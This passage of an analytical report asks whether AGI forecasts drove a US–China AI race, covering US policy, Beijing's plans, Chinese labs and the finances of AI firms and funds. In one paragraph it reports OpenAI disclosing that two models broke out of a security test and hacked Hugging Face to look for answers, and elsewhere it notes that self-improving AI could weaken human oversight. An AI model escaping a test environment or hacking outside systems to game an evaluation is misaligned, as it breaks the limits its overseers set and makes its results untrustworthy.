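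Aschenbrenner at least had a plan for using the lead. Gwern's question is harder for the commission to answer, because it proposed acquiring AGI and left even the programme's design to the executive branch. When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government.

### Altman's telephone call

According to The Japan Times (2025), Altman told Donald Trump in a 25-minute call days before the January 2025 inauguration that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration. He added that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres so that they could reach AGI before Chinese competitors.

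The companies had already made the deal, so the call could not have caused the investment. It could have helped them win the president's public support, which is valuable to anyone who needs permits and electricity. But Altman was also offering Trump a very large investment to announce, and The Japan Times describes Altman as appealing to Trump's love of big stories and big deals. Trump might have been just as pleased by a $100 billion investment in car factories. Altman's forecast was also about when AGI would arrive, and nothing in the account suggests he discussed how fast AI would improve afterwards.

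On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, later said it showed that Trump had been right. R1 could hardly have prompted the decision, though it could make the decision easier to defend.

Officials kept using China as a reason to weaken regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed does more for national security than safety rules do. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military power. In May the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose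 to China, but the ban did not become law. A belief in fast takeoff would make such arguments more persuasive, but Vance's examples were existing uses of AI.

Companies also used the argument to support a range of requests. In its suggestions for the administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. The White House published the plan in July 2025, promising to remove regulatory barriers, approve AI infrastructure faster, discourage state regulation and buy more AI for the government. Each of these measures could speed up AI. The plan's first line describes a race for "global dominance".

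### Racing without expecting AGI

Several officials responsible for these policies didn't believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning the race as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. The race language didn't fade when people who rejected the idea of a fast takeoff took charge of AI policy, which suggests that belief in a fast takeoff wasn't sustaining it.

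NSCAI's report is an earlier example. In 2021 the commissioners called for victory while denying that AI was a single breakthrough. Rivalry with China is evidently enough to make American officials talk about a race and want to go faster. The contest Sacks described can even be a race in this report's sense, if Washington hurries because it fears that Chinese technology will become the world's standard. But coming second by six months in that contest might lose American companies some customers, not leave the United States at the mercy of a superintelligence, as it might in a fast takeoff.

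Policy on chips did change. Many in the Biden administration expected AGI to be decisive, and they tried to keep advanced chips from China. The Trump administration scrapped a Biden rule on AI chip exports in May 2025. In November it approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in December it announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the government received a 25% cut. In January 2026, as Dubach notes, officials stopped refusing licences for such chips by default and began to review them case by case. A belief in fast takeoff may therefore have affected Washington's willingness to withhold chips from China more than its desire for American companies to hurry.

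The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because the two administrations differ in many other ways. Nvidia had lobbied hard against the controls, and Sacks had a case for selling chips that didn't depend on any AGI forecast, which was that China would build its own if it couldn't buy American ones. Krishnan also did not speak for everyone. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes national security circles as seeing a sprint to AGI that one country will win within a few years, though the paper recommends spreading AI through the economy instead. The comparison shows that officials can race without expecting a fast takeoff, but such an expectation may still influence officials who do hold it.

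RAND researchers came closer to testing that. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercise sessions in which participants advised an imaginary president. In the scenario, intelligence agencies first reported that China had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support because it believed its system had reached AGI.

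Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Beliefs about takeoff therefore seem to matter once officials face a crisis, and they can make officials either more aggressive or more willing to compromise.

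But the participants chose their own beliefs. Someone who already wanted to confront China might have found it easy to believe in a first-mover advantage, and the scenario gave everyone a Chinese crash programme to react to. A better experiment would randomly give some groups a briefing that predicted a fast takeoff and others one that predicted a slow takeoff. Another version could leave out the Chinese programme, to see whether the fast-takeoff briefing alone made people race. Many participants also recommended more investment and looser energy rules, which a government might want even if it expected no takeoff.

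### The Genesis Mission and RAND's open options

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which directed the Department of Energy's national laboratories to use AI to speed up science. In the order, the government explicitly adopted the Manhattan Project comparison that Aschenbrenner and the commission liked. However, the mission was meant to help scientists use AI, whereas the commission wanted a programme to build AGI.

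The funding was different too. A president can't appropriate money by executive order, and Dubach found that by May 2026 Congress had approved nothing close to the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner had in mind. The mission also left the AI companies in private hands. The Department of Energy already had many scientists in its laboratories who could use AI, which may be enough to explain the mission. American officials readily invoke the Manhattan Project when they want to sound ambitious, and Kuiken mentioned it alongside the Apollo programme.

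By 2026, some of the people who took superintelligence most seriously were advising Washington not to rush. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that it would endanger the United States if governments raced all-out because they expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient instead, to help deter conflict without disrupting technological progress.

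In September 2026 RAND published a longer strategy, whose aim was to keep America's options open. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes it, RAND sets out seven possible strategies, from American dominance to developing superintelligence jointly with China or halting development worldwide. The right choice depends on five uncertainties:

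- how close AI is to being too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can cooperate on restraint
- whether one country can gain a decisive advantage
- whether governments can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad.

Aschenbrenner had answered most of these questions with some confidence. RAND recommends spending money before the answers are known, for instance on technology to verify agreements, ways to monitor computing power and emergency plans. This advice takes the possibility of a fast takeoff seriously without calling for a race. Beijing might see it as less cautious, since the same strategy would overhaul America's security institutions to exploit AI and is meant to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage".

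The government had not adopted it. Clark thought that US policy in September 2026 was closest to the strategy RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product. He compared this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts or brakes. His own company was developing advanced AI, but his description matches the Action Plan.

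### What Aschenbrenner got wrong about the government

If *Situational Awareness* had been a self-fulfilling forecast, Washington should have moved towards the policies it described. Dubach's review, which covers events up to May 2026, helps show how far Washington moved.

| What Aschenbrenner expected or wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A government AGI project absorbs the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 | No takeover by December 2026 |
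| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | No such funding by May 2026 |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | The US made separate commercial deals |
| Tighter controls keep advanced chips from China | The US loosened them |
| The US keeps its most important data centres out of Gulf monarchies | Stargate UAE is under construction, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts |
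| Defence agencies work closely with AI companies | Partly true: Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract |

The state takeover is the most important of these predictions. Aschenbrenner thought the government would bring the leading laboratories together, voluntarily or not, and move their core researchers into a secure facility. By May 2026 the companies had not merged, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to create a joint project. In September 2026 it still dealt with them as independent companies through the voluntary White House Accord.

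Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government-directed project to build superintelligence had not come true, though a generous reader could say it was beginning to. He had allowed for a project run through defence contracts, and Dubach notes that Claude became the first AI model authorised for use on classified networks. But a contract to use a company's model is much less than a government project to build superintelligence. Stargate, the data-centre venture that Altman discussed with Trump, also had government support, but private investors were paying for it.

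Some analysts thought that a government takeover of the leading laboratories would be a mistake. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes these laboratories as private powers that increasingly rival states. He argues that Washington has to build strong relationships with them because they have the skills to develop new models and understand the models' weaknesses. In his view, a government that overstepped would slow innovation and make foreigners trust American technology less. An official who agreed with Aschenbrenner about the importance of superintelligence could therefore still leave the laboratories alone so that the United States stayed ahead.

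These misses make it hard to argue that Aschenbrenner's essay determined what Washington did, though it may still have had some influence, since a forecast can change events without coming true. The government did nearly the opposite of what he wanted on chip exports and the Gulf. It did adopt his enthusiasm for building data centres and power plants quickly, but the companies asking for permits wanted that too.

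His deadlines also have not passed yet. Krishnan's remark suggests that some important officials did not yet believe superintelligence was close. If so, the essay's main condition for a government project had not been met. Dubach likewise considers his verdict provisional, because the Genesis Mission could still grow into something larger and another administration could tighten export controls again.

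### What would show influence

Early drafts would be the most useful evidence. Kuiken presumably also knows when he first suggested a Manhattan Project to his fellow commissioners. If it was before June 2024, *Situational Awareness* can't have given him the idea, although it may have made his colleagues more receptive. If it was later, and his notes or emails mention the essay, the case for influence would be much stronger than one based only on the five-month gap.

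Unusual details borrowed from Aschenbrenner would also help show his influence. By 2024, a memo that warned of China and called for a Manhattan Project could have drawn on many sources. If it also predicted 100 million automated researchers or compared superintelligence to the Gulf War, it would probably owe something to him.

What Matheny and his colleagues wrote to each other and to Sullivan could show whether the forecasts influenced the 2022 chip controls. They may have argued that advanced chips would help China modernise its armed forces, or that whoever reached AGI first could dominate the world. If the records contain both arguments, they might also show which one persuaded officials who had been doubtful, and whether those officials would have settled for weaker controls without it.

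Testimony is easier to get but less reliable. An official who praises a forecast may just be citing a respectable source for a policy he already supported. It would be more convincing if an official had opposed a policy in writing, read a forecast, and then changed sides even though it hurt him politically. Records of Altman's call with Trump would also help, because they could show whether the White House had agreed to announce the data centres before Altman mentioned AGI. If it had, his forecast did little to secure the president's support.

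## Whether China is racing, and whether American forecasts changed its course

American forecasts could make Washington hurry regardless of what China did, but they could start a two-sided race only if Beijing responded. China's plans, spending and speeches are partly public, but the reasoning behind them mostly isn't, so it is easier to establish what China is pursuing than why.

### What Beijing plans to do with AI

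China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science and other industries. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The plan came out eight months after the White House's AI Action Plan and nearly a year after *AI 2027*. If either had persuaded China's leaders that superintelligence would be decisive, the Five-Year Plan was an obvious place to act on that belief, though they would have left out any secret programme.

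China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison is compatible with racing, since NSCAI's commissioners also compared AI to electricity while calling for an American victory.

The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of whether China is racing. In *AI 2027*, China starts to pool its AI compute in mid-2026. But Transformer reported in 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a state-led project to build AGI would need to.

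Beijing has also turned away chips. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, wrote in spring 2026 that none appeared to have been sold. If Beijing expected the next year or two to decide the future, it would probably have taken every chip it could get, but it might accept a delay to help its own chipmakers if it expected a contest lasting decades.

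Some analysts see more ambition in Beijing. Johnson (2025) reports that in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and argues that Xi's earlier statements presupposed a wish to build AGI even though he didn't use the term. But Johnson also finds that Xi gave equal weight to breakthroughs and wide use, and a leader who cared mainly about exports and factories could have said the same thing. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the fine horse of AI run both fast and steadily"), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, interpreted this to mean that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless.

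### Companies that want AGI

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that, in a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was still committed to building AGI. A month later, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department, and that its rival Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) would spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on pursuing AGI. Founders who are raising money have a reason to sound ambitious, as Altman did in 2017, but hiring is harder to dismiss as talk because it costs money.

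During 2026 these companies also began to talk openly about AI that improves itself. In March Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In September researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that sets out a route to AI that improves without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

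Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie gave an example that month, which Lü Qian reported in 吕 (2026), *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie: a minimal loop of recursive self-improvement has appeared"). Within two weeks, Zhipu had adapted a model to run on Chinese-made chips and more than tripled its throughput, with an AI agent doing most of the work. The company had built automatic checks for the agent's results, so each finished task could also help train the agent's successor. Tang said this was still a long way from full self-improvement, but that the loop had begun. This loop is a modest version of the software loop in Aschenbrenner's forecast of an intelligence explosion.

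Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it could make human oversight harder. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both quotations come from *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), who had the impression that Chinese companies believed in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

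That difference matters to whether they are racing, because a company can want AI that does most human work without expecting whoever builds it first to rule the world. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese laboratories take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most outsiders believe. But he says they see themselves as "fast followers" and expect to build on American work on alignment and security. Fast followers speed up when the leader does, because they have more to copy, but they need not fear coming second. Graylin adds that Chinese laboratories compete mostly with each other, just to survive. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke said something similar about American companies, so the fiercest competition may be within each country.

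### How far behind, and how much money

In spring 2026 Graylin put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. The security company Recorded Future (2025) had estimated three to six months. These figures may be based on different tests, and they can understate the American lead because companies test stronger models before releasing them.

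The difference in money is much larger. Graylin reports that American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, and he calls China's construction "just a fraction" of that. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its initial public offering. Microsoft alone had invested more than six times that much in OpenAI.

Low spending could mean that China isn't trying to win a race to superintelligence, or that it can't get the chips. At Tencent, for example, the reason is unclear. In November 2026 its managers told investors that newly tightened limits on advanced computing power would affect every Chinese developer and could delay the company's next model, as Dong Daoli recounts in 董 (2026), *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* ("Yao Shunyu's trade-offs at Hunyuan"). Tencent's models have roughly 700 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during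 training), while ByteDance and Moonshot are moving towards three to five trillion. Dong concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether Tencent is holding back by choice or for lack of compute. Yao's team believes that larger models work better and plans a much larger one next, so Tencent at least would probably spend more if it could get the chips.

### American race talk, as read in China

The clearest report of American language affecting a Chinese debate comes from Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, who heard a complaint about the AI Action Plan in Shanghai in 2025. The person who made it said that people who favour caution were losing influence, which could eventually make a government go faster. But that person didn't identify anything that China had sped up, and Xi had told the Politburo to win the advantage three months before the plan came out.

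*Situational Awareness* has Chinese readers too. In August 2026 the website Sina Finance published a column by Yu Huashen, 余 (2026), *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and frontier AI research"), that retold the essay's main forecasts. Yu described the intelligence explosion and wrote that the build-up of chips and power was opening a technological contest between nations. He introduced the essay after discussing existential risk, and warned that safety measures lagged far behind. American critics had complained that Aschenbrenner wanted to save the United States rather than humanity, but Yu used Aschenbrenner's forecasts in a column about saving humanity. A forecast can therefore lose its author's framing when it is retold in another country. This was one column in the financial press, published two years after the essay, so it isn't evidence of what the Politburo reads.

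Official reactions in September 2026 were cooler. After researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, a Global Times report relayed the warning to Chinese readers within two days of Axios's account; *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The same week, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

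This reaction is a problem for people who hope that alarm will restrain both sides, since a government that suspects its rival may see a plea for caution as a trick to keep it behind, and discount the danger because of who is describing it. It is also a problem for the critics, because China's leaders apparently heard American alarm and didn't conclude that they had to reach superintelligence first.

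### Chip controls and China's own chips

American policy has affected China more clearly than American essays have. Graylin argues that export controls held back Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC at first but also sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, which remain one to two generations behind the best Western chips. The Chinese government has pressed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

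However, Beijing wanted technological independence before the October 2022 controls. Johnson finds that Xi called for sovereignty over key technologies in 2018. The controls probably made an existing policy more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 purchases suggests that it then kept pursuing the policy without needing further pressure from the controls, since a company that relies on American chips could lose them again.

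Forecasts are responsible for a Chinese race only if belief in a fast takeoff made American export controls stricter and those controls made China race. The American record leaves the first link uncertain. The second is weak, because making chips at home is a sensible response to losing a supplier, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence, and in the meantime the controls leave Chinese laboratories with less compute.

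They may even have pushed China onto a different route. In the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, Yang Jianlei admitted that China still depended on foreigners for advanced training chips, but argued that a foreign blockade and vast domestic demand could together free it from the West's "brute-force" habit of piling up compute and electricity. His essay, part of the journal's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more of?"), calls AI a tool of production and rejects the idea that it is a new form of life. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects that each country imagines the future that suits what it already has, factories in China and chips in the United States. China may be building something different from the American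 programme, rather than copying it as a rival would in a simple security dilemma.

The controls have more clearly damaged trust. The Wire China article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke lists other American measures that made cooperation harder, such as leaving Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and putting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

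### Working models as examples

American products may have influenced Chinese companies more than any forecast did. DeepSeek's R1 came soon after OpenAI's o1, and Chow's June 2026 article describes Chinese companies taking up self-improvement as they tried to close the gap with Anthropic, which had just announced that it was getting closer to self-improvement. But the timing doesn't quite fit, since Luo gave her speech in March, three months before that announcement, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a Chinese scientist who was writing about recursively self-improving machines in 2015. The idea was already in China, and companies there may have made it a goal when AI agents became good enough to make it practical.

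The government drew a different lesson from the same progress. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that when Zhipu and DeepSeek caught up with Western models in 2024, Beijing redoubled its efforts to get businesses to use AI. In a summary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly finds that after R1, China gave more priority to AI as a source of economic growth and continued to pursue self-sufficiency. If success at the frontier had convinced officials that a decisive advantage was within reach, they would more likely have concentrated compute in the laboratory that had succeeded.

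### The "Qiushi" article

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published an article signed Qing Yuan, 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and even threaten human survival.

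The warning takes up one sentence of a long article, and the proposed remedies are mild compared with the danger. Qing Yuan wanted countries to build trust through joint work on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to leave industry room to experiment, and to keep AI under human control. Qing Yuan also blamed unnamed countries for eroding trust between the great powers with repeated export controls. The fear of an intelligence explosion had thus reached one of the Party's most authoritative publications, but without Aschenbrenner's call to reach superintelligence first or the pause campaigners' call to slow down.

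Analysts disagree about how much weight it carries. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others, jacquesthibs adds, may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, as something closer to a burst of intelligence. Yu's column on Aschenbrenner used the more literal *zhineng baozha*, so the wording is not evidence that Qing Yuan borrowed from *Situational Awareness*.

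Two weeks later the People's Daily published 张 (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy of social sciences. Zhang listed loss of control among the risks but didn't repeat the warning about human survival. If the leadership had wanted officials to adopt that phrase, it would probably have spread further by then, although two weeks is a short time and Zhang is not a senior figure.

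Events may have alarmed the Party more than forecasts did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to look for the answers. In response, *Qiushi*'s website published 钟 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Its author, Zhong Yan, retold Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of losing control completely, and concluded that the risk was real. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for the incident and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. Qing Yuan's remark about models escaping constraints fits this incident well, but the fear of an intelligence explosion must come from a prediction, because no such explosion has happened.

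Alarm about superintelligence had also appeared in state media before the July incident. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The Party press has therefore published a scientist who wanted caution as well as officials who want speed.

### What outsiders cannot see

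Outsiders can read China's plans and count some of its data centres, but they can't know what the Politburo discusses, how much compute the armed forces use, which models Chinese laboratories have not released, or whether anyone senior has read *AI 2027*. Kuiken therefore thought Washington should assume the worst. A project on the scale that Aschenbrenner describes would be harder to hide, because it would need an enormous concentration of chips and power, and China is short of chips. But a change of mind at the top would leave no trace until the government acted on it. Graylin warns that the government can direct private companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake, so it could start a crash programme with existing laboratories.

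The three positions can each explain most of the record.

| Fact | Forecasts help create the race | The race has other causes | Alarm leads to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's main AI plan has no AGI target | Beijing has not yet reached its threshold | It sees AI as an economic tool | Officials see no prize worth the danger |
| Laboratory leaders discuss self-improving AI | American talk spread the goal | AI agents made it practical | Tang also warned about oversight |
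| China makes more of its own chips | American race fears led to the controls | Xi wanted independence by 2018 | No clear explanation |
| *Qiushi* warns about human survival | It also blames American controls for lost trust | OpenAI's July incident raised concern | The warnings got through |

The middle explanations require the least guesswork, because most of them rest on events that came before the forecasts or on products that people could use. The claim that forecasts create the race depends on a threshold that Beijing hasn't crossed, and nobody can say where it is. The *Qiushi* article supports the restraint position, but Beijing had rejected American calls to slow down only two months earlier, and it has since accepted only a dialogue and a promise of "joint guardrails" after Trump and Xi met in November.

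The critics' story would look much stronger if Beijing began to pool its companies' compute, bought every American chip on offer and told its officials that the United States was about to win everything. It would be stronger still if those officials quoted an American forecast to explain the hurry.

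## Whether the forecasts moved investors and AI companies

Unlike Beijing, the founders of the leading AI companies have left public evidence of their motives. Several of them took predictions about superintelligence seriously, worried about who would build it, and started a company partly for that reason. Those predictions came years before *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, so the founding stories can show how takeoff forecasts may influence people, but not what effect those two had. Investors' motives are harder to establish, because someone who wants a profit and someone who expects an intelligence explosion may buy the same shares.

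### Companies founded out of fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but came to believe it would probably kill everyone unless somebody worked out how to make it friendly. Hagey describes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* how Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped the company meet Peter Thiel, an investor who was also funding the institute.

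The DeepMind founder was Shane Legg, who used to comment on the blog where Yudkowsky wrote and had received a prize from the institute. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and Thiel's firm Founders Fund became DeepMind's first major investor. Legg was already writing academic papers on machine intelligence and might have co-founded DeepMind without Yudkowsky. Founders Fund's investment would have been harder to replace. Most people considered AI a dead end at the time, Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, recalled in an interview summarised by Shortform (2026).

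In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed telling this to a man who wanted companies like his to stop, so he had a reason to exaggerate when he ranked Yudkowsky above everyone else, but his claim about DeepMind matches Hagey's account.

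Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Hagey writes that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI. In early 2015 Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December. In 2017 two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

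These emails, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, are better evidence than anything from Washington or Beijing. The founders were writing privately, so they had less reason to exaggerate than Altman did when he asked intelligence officials for money. They feared that a rival would gain something like a decisive strategic advantage and responded by building AI themselves, which is a race by the definition used here.

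Anthropic began with a disagreement among people who were already building advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company that would give safety more weight, and they thought it had to build frontier models to study the dangers and influence the industry. Alarm at OpenAI's pace was only part of the reason for the split, which Amodei has also attributed to differences over vision and trust. Anthropic soon became a strong competitor to OpenAI.

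The same warnings also brought cautious people into these companies. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a summary of Hagey's biography of Altman, describes Thiel's worry that OpenAI had absorbed the belief that AI could destroy humanity. Altman was confident he had already dealt with the internal dissidents. If he was right, OpenAI lost some of its caution while keeping the speed that fear had helped create.

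### How much sooner

Somebody would probably have built similar companies eventually, even without the founders' fears, because AI that can do people's jobs is worth a fortune. This argument is convincing for 2026, when cloud companies can't keep up with demand, but less so for 2010, when DeepMind had no product and few investors were interested. The founders' fears therefore matter mainly for how much earlier the companies appeared.

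Much of the technical progress didn't depend on the forecasts. Researchers at the University of Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that led many technology companies to invest in neural networks. Google had started its own deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI's main contribution was to bet early that much larger language models would be much more capable, and then to release a chatbot to the public in 2022. Google had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but had not released it, perhaps because it had a profitable search business to protect.

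Without DeepMind and OpenAI, comparable language models might have arrived one to three years later. That is a guess based on how close Google was, and it could be too low because Google's researchers could learn from OpenAI's results. Chips would have kept improving, so a company that started late could have trained larger models straight away. If latecomers made up half of the lost time, AI in 2026 would be six to eighteen months behind where it is now.

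Such a delay is long compared with the forecast takeoffs, though not with the decades that many people once expected AGI to take. In *AI 2027*, American officials agonise over a lead of a few months.

### A fund built on a forecast

The link between a forecast and investment is more direct for Aschenbrenner's investment firm, Situational Awareness LP, because his best-known qualification was a prediction about AI. The firm's anchor investors were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to *situational awareness lp* (2026).

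Large American investment managers must disclose many of their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reports that his fund's disclosed holdings more than doubled in the first quarter, to $13.68 billion. But $8.46 billion of that was in put options on nearly every major AI chip company, which gain value when those companies' share prices fall. The fund was also investing in bitcoin-mining companies that were converting their sites to host AI. Aschenbrenner apparently expected a shortage of sites with enough power to run AI chips and thought investors were paying too much for the chipmakers.

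Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, had borrowed heavily to increase its AI bets, and when AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, its banks demanded more collateral. The fund nearly collapsed and sold a large part of its public shares to the hedge fund Citadel, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) reports that its disclosed holdings fell from $20.24 billion at the end of June to $1.58 billion at the end of September.

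The largest remaining position was $441 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI chips. About $1 billion of the rest was in call options, which gain when prices rise, on companies such as the power supplier Bloom Energy and the memory maker SanDisk. A 13F values options at the price of the underlying shares, which can be far more than the options are worth. It also omits cash, stakes in private companies and short sales, in which a fund bets against a company by selling borrowed shares. The latest disclosed figure, $1.58 billion, is therefore not the size of the fund.

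In a letter to his investors on November 24, Aschenbrenner predicted that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way to superintelligence in 2028. In the 2024 essay he had expected superintelligence by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that his fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, which implies that it had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. The fund has stopped borrowing and isn't taking new money for now.

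The fund is tiny compared with the companies building data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. The fund's disclosed holdings in June would have covered nine days of that spending, and those in September less than one. Buying existing shares pays the seller rather than the company, although a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money. The fund's investment in Anthropic, its largest private holding before the company went public, was more likely to pay for AI development directly.

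Aschenbrenner's trades also show that people who believe in a fast takeoff don't always invest in the companies that supply AI developers. Nvidia sells more of the essential chips than any other company, but in November he expected it to lose value. Other investors watched his fund's filings closely, so his example may have influenced more money than the fund controlled, but nobody has measured how many copied its trades.

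### What the cloud companies spend

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles data on capital spending by the five companies that account for most AI infrastructure. The total was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The table combines these figures with the forecasts that four of the companies gave in October 2026, as reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

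| Capital spending, $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
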